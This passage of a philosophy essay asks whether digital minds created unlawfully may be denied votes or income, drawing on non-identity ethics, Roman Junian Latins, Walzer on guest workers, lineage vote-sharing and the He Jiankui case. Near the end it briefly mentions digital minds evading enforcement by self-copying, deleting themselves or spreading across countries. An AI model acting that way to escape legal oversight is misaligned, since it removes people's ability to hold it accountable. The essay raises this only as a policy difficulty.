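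Magnusson gives another example, which avoids the objection that the airline was merely lucky because it could not have known about the crash. A factory in a poor country employs local people in dangerous conditions for less than a fair wage, though they have no better-paid work available. The owners know that the workers gain overall, but they are still exploiting them. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) say in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that the law of negligence is similar. Someone who carelessly pollutes drinking water is liable to the people it injures, even if they did not exist at the time. Anyone who negligently injures someone remains liable even if the victim gains some other benefit that outweighs the injury.

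In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman applies this kind of reasoning to having children. He believes that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that a fourteen-year-old mother cannot provide them. In his view, a child who grows up glad to be alive can still blame her. The child's gladness comes from an attachment to his own life that he could not have had before he existed, so it was never a reason for her to have him.

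These views would protect unlawfully created minds to different degrees. Magnusson defends a right to minimally decent conditions, including health, shelter, adequate care and protection from abuse. A digital mind with secure hardware and a steady income could have the equivalent of all these without being able to vote. Such a right might therefore forbid cutting off a mind's income but allow a ban on its voting.

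Woodward's example supports a stronger claim, because Smith's complaint is about unequal treatment and does not depend on how well his life is going. A defender of reduced status could reply that racial discrimination is arbitrary, whereas limiting the votes of illegal copies has a purpose. That may be true, but the dispute is then about deterrence and containment again, and the fact that the copies would not otherwise exist does not help settle it.

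Parfit objects to explaining these cases by rights because the people concerned might waive them. He describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was fourteen when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. Even if his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could say that he waived it. Parfit admits that other people might not waive theirs, and that their rights might then provide some objection.

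Hurley and Weinberg answer that endorsing an act afterwards is not the same as consenting to it. The man's letter shows that he is better off existing, but not whether his mother wronged him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the supposed waiver to emergency heart surgery on an unconscious patient, whose consent doctors presume because they cannot ask for it. But an official who is about to deny a digital mind the vote can ask whether it consents. Many minds would presumably say that they are glad to exist and would also like to vote.

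Another objection is that a right not to be created in bad conditions would imply that some blameless people had done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child is certain to be born a slave. If the child has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple seem to have violated it by having the child, but it is hard to believe they did anything wrong.

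This defence is a serious objection to blaming parents, but it does not excuse a state that imposes reduced status. We are reluctant to blame the couple largely because other people enslave their child. Similarly, the legislature is responsible when the law denies a digital mind the vote, even if the creator should not have made the mind. The mind can complain that the state is treating it unequally now without claiming a right not to have been created.

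### Minds designed to accept less

Existing minds might agree to have fewer entitlements, and a creator could make this more likely by design. For example, a firm could create a digital accountant that finds politics tedious and says, when asked, that it does not want a vote. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations. They also recommend designing and treating AIs so that those able to judge their own creation are likely to approve of it.

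But they do not think agreement is enough. They hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, but warn that consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as an adult human. They are especially worried about consent that somebody has engineered. For the same reason, they think people should try not to make minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been made.

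The recommendation and the warning are compatible. A mind may approve of its creation because its life is good, or because its designer made it unable to disapprove. Its approval is evidence of good treatment only if it could have disapproved. Velleman has a related worry about humans, who nearly always become attached to their lives, however bad their circumstances. He thinks it rather cruel to give people lives they are "forced to be thankful for". A digital mind's designer could make that attachment as strong as the designer liked.

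The designer of an unlawfully created mind may also be the person who broke the law. A firm that wanted cheap labour would try to make contented workers, and a faction that wanted votes would make minds eager to vote. It would be strange for the state to treat preferences chosen by an offender as the mind's agreement to a rule the state made. A stolen copy of a human emulation may not have been designed to accept anything, and it will want to vote as much as its original does.

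If the accountant has no interest in voting, the law does not need to forbid it. The accountant can abstain, and can vote later if it changes its mind. A ban makes a practical difference only to minds that would otherwise vote, and they are the least likely to have agreed to it. The state might still fear that a creator would persuade 300,000 apathetic copies to vote just before an election. That could justify some limit, but because of the risk to the election rather than the copies' consent.

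Consent is an even weaker reason to withhold income. A mind designed to want very little might happily refuse a basic income while its employer paid for its hardware. If the employer went out of business, the mind would need the money to keep running. The state could let it decline the payments without taking away its right to claim them later.

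## Temporary limits and limits that apply to every new mind

A legislature may be able to deter unlawful creation and limit its effects without permanently lowering a mind's legal status because of what its creator did. It could give the restriction an end date, apply it to lawfully created minds as well, or take something from the creator instead. Ancient Rome had a lower status that people could leave in several ways, and many held it because someone else had not followed the rules.

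### Freed slaves in Rome

A Roman owner who freed a slave could make the slave a citizen if the conditions listed by Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, were met (*Gai Institutiones*, translated by Poste, 1904). The slave had to be at least thirty, the owner had to hold full legal title, and the owner had to use an official procedure, such as a declaration before a magistrate or a clause in a will. Some owners instead announced the slave's freedom informally among friends, in a letter or at a banquet. Under a law called the lex Iunia, slaves released this way became free but not citizens. Lawyers called them Junian Latins, because the law gave them much the same standing as settlers in Rome's Latin colonies.

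Junian Latins were a little like unlawfully created minds, since they often had a lower status because an owner had left out a legal step. According to *Junian Latinity in the Roman Empire* (López Barja, Masi Doria and Roth, 2023), they had the same rights and freedoms during their lives as freed slaves who were citizens. The main exceptions concerned inheritance. A Junian Latin could not make a will or inherit directly under someone else's, though he could benefit from a trust.

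When Junian Latins died, their property went to the former owner. *The Institutes of Justinian*, a sixth-century textbook, describes them as losing their liberty with their last breath. Gaius explains the property rule in the third book of Poste's translation. Before the lex Iunia, a magistrate protected these people's freedom in practice, but they were still slaves in law, so whatever they had belonged to the owner. Making them legally free would have ended the owner's claim. The law's author did not want a favour to the slave to wrong the owner, so he kept the old rule for their property.

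This arrangement gave owners a reason to ignore the official procedure. An owner who freed a slave formally might inherit nothing if the freedman left children, but an owner who did so informally, for example over dinner, could expect to inherit everything. Reduced status could similarly reward lawbreaking if it left a digital mind dependent on the firm that made it.

Junian Latins could become citizens in several ways. The former owner could free them again, this time formally. A Latin who had married before seven witnesses could apply once the couple had a one-year-old child. Others qualified by serving six years in the guards at Rome, by importing grain for six years in a large ship, or by running a mill in the city for three years. A Latin with at least 200,000 sesterces could qualify by spending half his fortune on building a house in Rome. The emperor could also grant citizenship, but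 Trajan ruled that a Latin who obtained it this way without the former owner's consent would revert to Latin status at death.

Most of these routes would make poor models for digital minds. Several were open only to the rich, and a second freeing depended on the owner who had made the mistake. The rule about a one-year-old child would be the worst model, because it would reward minds for making more minds. But a Junian Latin did not have to repay anyone for the owner's omission. The state offered citizenship in return for three years of milling, which was useful work.

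The children did less well in some respects. A child whose first birthday qualified the parents became a citizen with them, and under a later rule the child of a citizen mother was a citizen from birth. Other children were freeborn Latins. A chapter in López Barja and colleagues argues that these children could not use the two routes to citizenship meant for freed slaves: having a child who reached the age of one, and being freed a second time. They could still qualify by running a mill or importing grain, but the chapter describes their prospects as quite limited, while acknowledging that the evidence is obscure. So these children, who had never been enslaved, had fewer ways to become citizens than their parents. A legislature that gives unlawfully created minds a route to full status would have to make sure that their copies have one too.

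Individuals could leave the status, but it lasted more than five hundred years. The emperor Justinian abolished it in the sixth century, when it had become rare, and made all freed slaves citizens.

The lex Aelia Sentia, a law of AD 4, created a much harsher status for other freed slaves. It covered those whose owners had chained or branded them as punishment, those whom a court had convicted after torture, and those sent to fight in the arena. If an owner later freed them, they ranked with foreign enemies who had surrendered to Rome. In Poste's translation, Gaius says that no statute or decree gave them any way to become citizens. They could not live in Rome or within a hundred miles of it. If one of them did, the authorities were to sell him back into slavery, and no later owner could free him.

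Rome therefore reserved permanent exclusion from citizenship for people it regarded as criminals, even if the only evidence was that an owner had once put them in chains. Junian Latins, whose owners had merely got the procedure wrong when freeing them, could still become citizens. A lifelong voting ban would treat an unlawfully created mind more like the supposed criminals, although the mind is as innocent of its creator's offence as the Junian Latins were of their owners' mistakes. Roman slave law is hardly a moral authority, but the proposal could be harsher than Roman law on this point.

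### Walzer on living under laws without a vote

Michael Walzer objects to any arrangement in which people live under a government indefinitely without being able to join it. One of his examples is the metics of ancient Athens, foreigners who lived and worked in the city. They had to help defend it, but neither they nor their descendants could vote, and they received no share of the corn the city distributed. Aristotle, himself a metic, thought that economic necessity governed such people's lives and that politics was for citizens. Walzer replies that the citizens made decisions about war, public spending and corn that affected the metics, and so ruled them without their consent, which he regards as tyranny.

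He makes the same argument about the guest workers whom West Germany, Switzerland and other rich countries recruited after the Second World War. These workers had agreed to the terms and could go home, but Walzer thinks that agreeing once, on arrival, cannot authorise a government to make new laws for someone year after year. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, a summary for students, he concludes that a country should either make such people citizens or not let them in to begin with.

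An unlawfully created mind with no vote would live under laws on energy prices, hardware and deletion that other people could change at any time. Unlike a guest worker, it would never have agreed to the terms.

A defender of reduced status can answer that West Germany invited its workers, whereas the state tried to prevent this mind from existing. That weakens the comparison. But Walzer objects to how a state rules the people who live in it, whether or not it invited them. He also thinks a state may not expel non-members who already live in its territory. If deletion is the nearest thing to expulsion for a digital mind, the state may not delete it, and Walzer's argument then requires a path to citizenship.

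The path can take time, and Walzer himself allows a state to require a period of residence and some qualifications. *Guest Workers*, a chapter in a book on the ethics of immigration, defends a similar position on Turkish workers in Germany. It argues that the benefits of their jobs don't justify the workers' subordination, because Germany could have provided the same benefits while also giving political rights to everyone who stayed long enough.

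In *Guestworkers and second-class citizenship*, Stilz examines three objections to asking guest workers to give up some rights: that nobody can waive a claim to membership, that the exchange is exploitative, and that it lets other people dominate the workers. She concludes that these objections do not rule out every restriction. A worker who plans to go home after two years might reasonably accept a contract that a permanent resident should refuse. That reasoning is hard to extend to a mind that will spend its whole existence in one place.

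In BBVA OpenMind's *Immigration and Citizenship*, the political theorist Joseph Carens argues that adult immigrants form ties and interests in their new country, so their claim to belong becomes stronger the longer they stay. He says that at some point they have become members, and the state ought to recognise this. He adds that in a democracy everyone who lives under the laws on a continuing basis should have a say in them, once old enough to act independently.

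Carens's argument supports a waiting period for immigrants because they grew up somewhere else. It also supports citizenship from birth for children born in the country to settled immigrants, because they will grow up there. A copy of a long-standing citizen remembers growing up in the country, speaks the language and has followed local politics for decades, so Carens's reasoning gives almost no reason to make it wait. The case is different for a mind designed from scratch last week. The reason for delaying a copy would have to be the danger to elections, and the delay should last no longer than that danger.

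### A waiting period for every new mind

The state could make every new digital mind wait before voting, whether or not its creator had a permit. Officials would only need to know when each mind first ran, so they would not need to keep a register of unlawful minds that employers could consult. Politicians would also have some reason to keep the wait short, because it would apply to their own lawfully made copies.

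A waiting period only delays mass-produced votes, but seven years would give a faction's opponents time to pass new laws, persuade some of the copies or win over other voters.

The law would also have to specify whether the seven years are calendar years or years as the mind experiences them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed of its computer. A mind running at a hundred times human speed would therefore experience seven calendar years as seven centuries. If the law counted subjective years, the same mind would qualify in about twenty-six days, and anyone who wanted votes quickly would have a reason to buy faster computers.

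Other voters need calendar time to respond to a sudden change in the electorate, while a copy needs subjective time to have its own experiences and perhaps come to disagree with its original. If a law counted only calendar time, a creator could make 300,000 copies, store them switched off for seven years, and start them on the morning of the election with their original opinions intact. The law could require a minimum of both, such as three calendar years and three years of experience. This would stop creators from getting around the wait by speeding up copies or storing them, but a very fast mind would still spend what felt like centuries without a vote. A short calendar period, combined with some limit on the number of copies, seems the least bad compromise.

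### One vote per lineage

Shulman and Bostrom's rule that people must share one vote with their copies could apply to every lineage, meaning an original and all the copies descended from it, whether or not the copies are lawful. An original with 300 copies would then belong to a lineage of 301 members who share one vote.

| Rule | Original's vote | Each copy's vote | Lineage's total |
|---|---|---|---|
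| Everyone has a full vote | 1 | 1 | 301 |
| Unlawful copies have no vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One vote per lineage | 1/301 | 1/301 | 1 |

Vote-sharing and a ban on the copies' votes protect elections equally well, but they take voting power from different minds. Compared with a rule that gives everyone a full vote, vote-sharing makes each of the 301 members lose 99.7% of a vote. Compared with a ban on unlawful copies' votes, it gives each copy a third of one per cent of a vote and takes nearly all of the original's vote. This seems fair if the original chose to make the copies. Vote-sharing also formally makes the copies voters, although 1/301 of a vote is close to none.

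The law would have to specify what happens if the members disagree. Suppose 200 of them support one candidate and 101 support another. If each member casts a fraction of a vote, the candidates get 0.66 and 0.34 of a vote. If the majority decides how to cast a whole vote, its candidate gets all of it, including the shares of the 101 who supported the other candidate.

Deciding the lineage's vote by majority could give each member more influence than a 1/301 share. If the other 300 members voted as independently as tossed coins, they would split evenly about 4.6% of the time, and the remaining member would then decide the lineage's vote. But copies usually begin with the same opinions, so a tie would be much less likely. Letting each member cast a fraction of a vote is simpler, and it still counts the minority's votes.

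Roman inheritance law used a similar method. According to Poste's translation, if one son survived a man and another had died leaving children, the surviving son took half the estate and the dead son's children shared the other half, however many there were. Roman lawyers called this dividing by stems instead of by heads. But if a man left no children or brothers, only his brothers' children, each of them took an equal share.

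Dividing by stems makes sense when grandchildren take their dead father's place. A copy does not take its original's place, since the original is usually still running, and the copy's claim to a vote comes from living under the law. Bostrom and Shulman give the lineage rule better support. They point out that we hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two related instances of an AI may be more alike than one person is at twenty and at sixty. They suggest that such instances might share some rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or reputation. This argument is strong just after copying but weakens as the copies diverge.

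After twenty years, a copy might have a different profession, friends and politics, but it would still have 1/301 of a vote because of its ancestry. Its own copies would join the same lineage and further reduce every member's share. The rule treats lawful and unlawful minds alike, but as a permanent rule it meets several parts of the caste test, because the small vote is fixed at creation, passes to descendants and is hard to escape. A lineage could instead share a vote for a few years before each member received its own, which would make the sharing a waiting period during which nobody is completely excluded.

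Theft is a difficult case because the victim would lose most of its vote. The law could let victims keep a full vote and make only the stolen copies share one. But then 300,000 members of a faction could each make one copy and report it stolen. Each copy would be the only one from its theft, so it would get a whole vote, and the faction would still gain 300,000 extra votes. An exemption for theft would therefore have to require convincing evidence that the theft happened, which genuine victims might not have.

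The lineage rule also does not cover loyal voters that a firm designs from scratch, since they are not copies of anyone. A creator might also edit each copy slightly and claim to have made a new mind. The state would have to decide how much editing starts a new lineage, and people would make just enough edits to qualify.

A shared basic income would be much harsher than a shared vote. If each lineage received $20,000 a year, the 301 members would get about $66 each. A mind that costs $1,000 a year to run could not live on that, and neither could a human original who had copied their own brain. A fund could pay each member's basic running costs and divide only the remaining money among lineages.

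### Identifiers and copying limits

Rules about lineages and waiting periods work only if officials can tell one mind from another. *Legal Personhood—Three Prong Bundle Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a test of legal rights that ignores how a mind came to exist. Under this test, a digital mind could claim a right if it could understand and exercise that right, it could understand and carry out the attached duties, and the courts could hold it to account if it did not. A mind that can spread itself across a network might have fewer rights than one on a single server, because the authorities could not easily restrain it. But it could gain more rights by moving to one server and proving that it had left no copies behind.

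This test has the advantage that a mind can change its own position. In the discussion below the post, its author suggests giving every digital mind a unique identifier when it is created, in case courts cannot otherwise tell an original from its copies. Minds that courts could not identify might have few legal rights or none.

A rule like that could bring reduced status back by accident. Creators who break the law are the least likely to register what they make, so most minds without an identifier would be unlawfully created. To keep the rule neutral, the state would have to issue an identifier to any mind that came forward, without asking whether its creator had a permit. It would also have to make coming forward safe, since few minds would do so if officials might delete them.

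Limits on future copying can apply to everyone too. An unlawfully created mind would have the same chance of a permit as any other mind. Officials could keep the population on target by subtracting the number of unlawfully created minds from later quotas. If the quota was 100,000 a year and a faction made 300,000 minds illegally, the state would issue no permits for three years. That would be hard on people who had waited lawfully for a permit, but they would only have to wait longer, and nobody's legal status would be permanently reduced.

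Subtracting the minds from the creator's own allowance, where possible, would be fairer. A firm licensed to make 100 minds a year that made 101 could make only 99 the next year. This works well for a firm that expects to stay in business and wants more permits, but it has no effect on a thief who never had a permit or a faction that needs to win only one election.

### Taking the gain from the creator

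The most direct way to spare the mind is to punish its creator instead. A state could take away the creator's own vote, basic income or right to make further minds. These burdens would fall on the person who broke the law, and a court could impose them after a trial.

Taking away a creator's vote offsets only one copy's vote, so a creator who made 300 copies would still gain 299 votes. Basic income has the same problem when the creator controls the copies' money, since the creator would lose one payment and receive 300.

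The state could try to take votes from the whole faction. In the example with 400,000 members and 300,000 copies, it could reduce each member's vote to a quarter and let every copy vote in full. The members would then have 100,000 votes and the copies 300,000, which is the same total the faction had before the copies were made. But some members would have known nothing about the plan, and the state would be punishing them for belonging to a political movement. Secret ballots and informal membership would also make it hard to establish who belonged to the faction.

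The state has better options where money is involved, because it can take more from a creator than one person's share. A court could confiscate everything a firm earned from an unlawfully created mind and make the firm pay the mind's running costs until the mind found other work. The court could also let the mind leave at once for another employer. The firm would gain nothing from breaking the law, and the mind would be better off.

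Confiscation alone would not deter a creator who expected to escape detection. If a firm makes $1 million from each unlicensed mind and has a one in ten chance of being caught, it expects to lose only $100,000 of that to confiscation. A penalty of $10 million would remove the expected profit, if the firm could pay it. A higher chance of detection would allow a smaller penalty. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine everything on a private computer, report only whether a crime is taking place, and discard its memories of the search. This would make detection more likely without revealing the owner's other secrets.

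Some creators would still escape. A thief may leave no trace, a firm may go bankrupt, and a digital mind may delete itself once its copies are running. Bostrom and Shulman note that organisations of selfless minds could spread across several countries, so no single state could do much to stop them. They say it is unclear whether tracing cyberattacks will become easier or harder.

Other creators could be caught but would accept the punishment. A committed party leader might willingly lose one vote, or go to prison, to secure a permanent majority, and may even expect a pardon if the party wins control of the government. Penalties work best against firms that want money and will still exist to pay, and worst against people who want political power. In those cases the state would need to limit the copies' votes, but it could make all new minds wait a short time before voting instead of banning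 the unlawful ones for life.

### The children born from illegal gene editing

A state has already had to decide what to do about people who were created unlawfully. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. A third child, from another couple, was born the following year.

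Chinese rules already prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences, and the court found that all three had forged ethics documents. The health authorities also banned them for life from working in assisted reproduction, which is similar to taking away a creator's right to make more minds. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

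China punished the scientists. The children remained with their parents, and no law gave them a lower status than other Chinese children. The authorities kept the children's identities secret, whereas a state that enforced reduced status would need a record of who had it. China evidently thought it could condemn what He Jiankui did, and deter others, without taking anything from the children.

This is good evidence that a state can separate the creator's guilt from the child's status, but the case was in some ways easy. There were only three children, they could not vote until they turned eighteen, and He had no political use for them. A government facing 300,000 adult copies would have a problem that China did not. The case is closer to that of a firm with one unlicensed mind, or a laboratory that runs a single emulation without permission.

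In 2019 the provincial government promised the children medical observation and follow-up visits. In 2022 two Chinese bioethicists, Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng, proposed a research centre to look after their health and wellbeing, arguing that the children were vulnerable because the editing might have caused genetic errors. The two wanted He, his former university and the government to take responsibility for the children's welfare, and He to contribute to their medical costs. The children's unlawful origin was thus a reason to give them more than others have, at their creator's expense.

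Qiu and Lei also recommended sequencing the children's genomes regularly and, when they grew up and wanted children, testing their embryos, to find genetic errors that might pass to the next generation. If the tests are voluntary, they give the children useful information that other parents lack, but if they are compulsory, the children will face lifelong medical surveillance and a restriction on their reproduction because of something He Jiankui did before they were born.

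Even compulsory tests for a gene-edited child would have a reason that a copying ban on unlawfully created minds lacks. Doctors can check whether an edited gene is harmful, but an unlawful origin does not in itself give an inspector anything to examine in the mind. If a creator had damaged a mind by copying it badly, the state could offer to examine and repair it, and could reasonably stop anyone from copying the damage. It would have the same reason to do this if the creator had held a permit.
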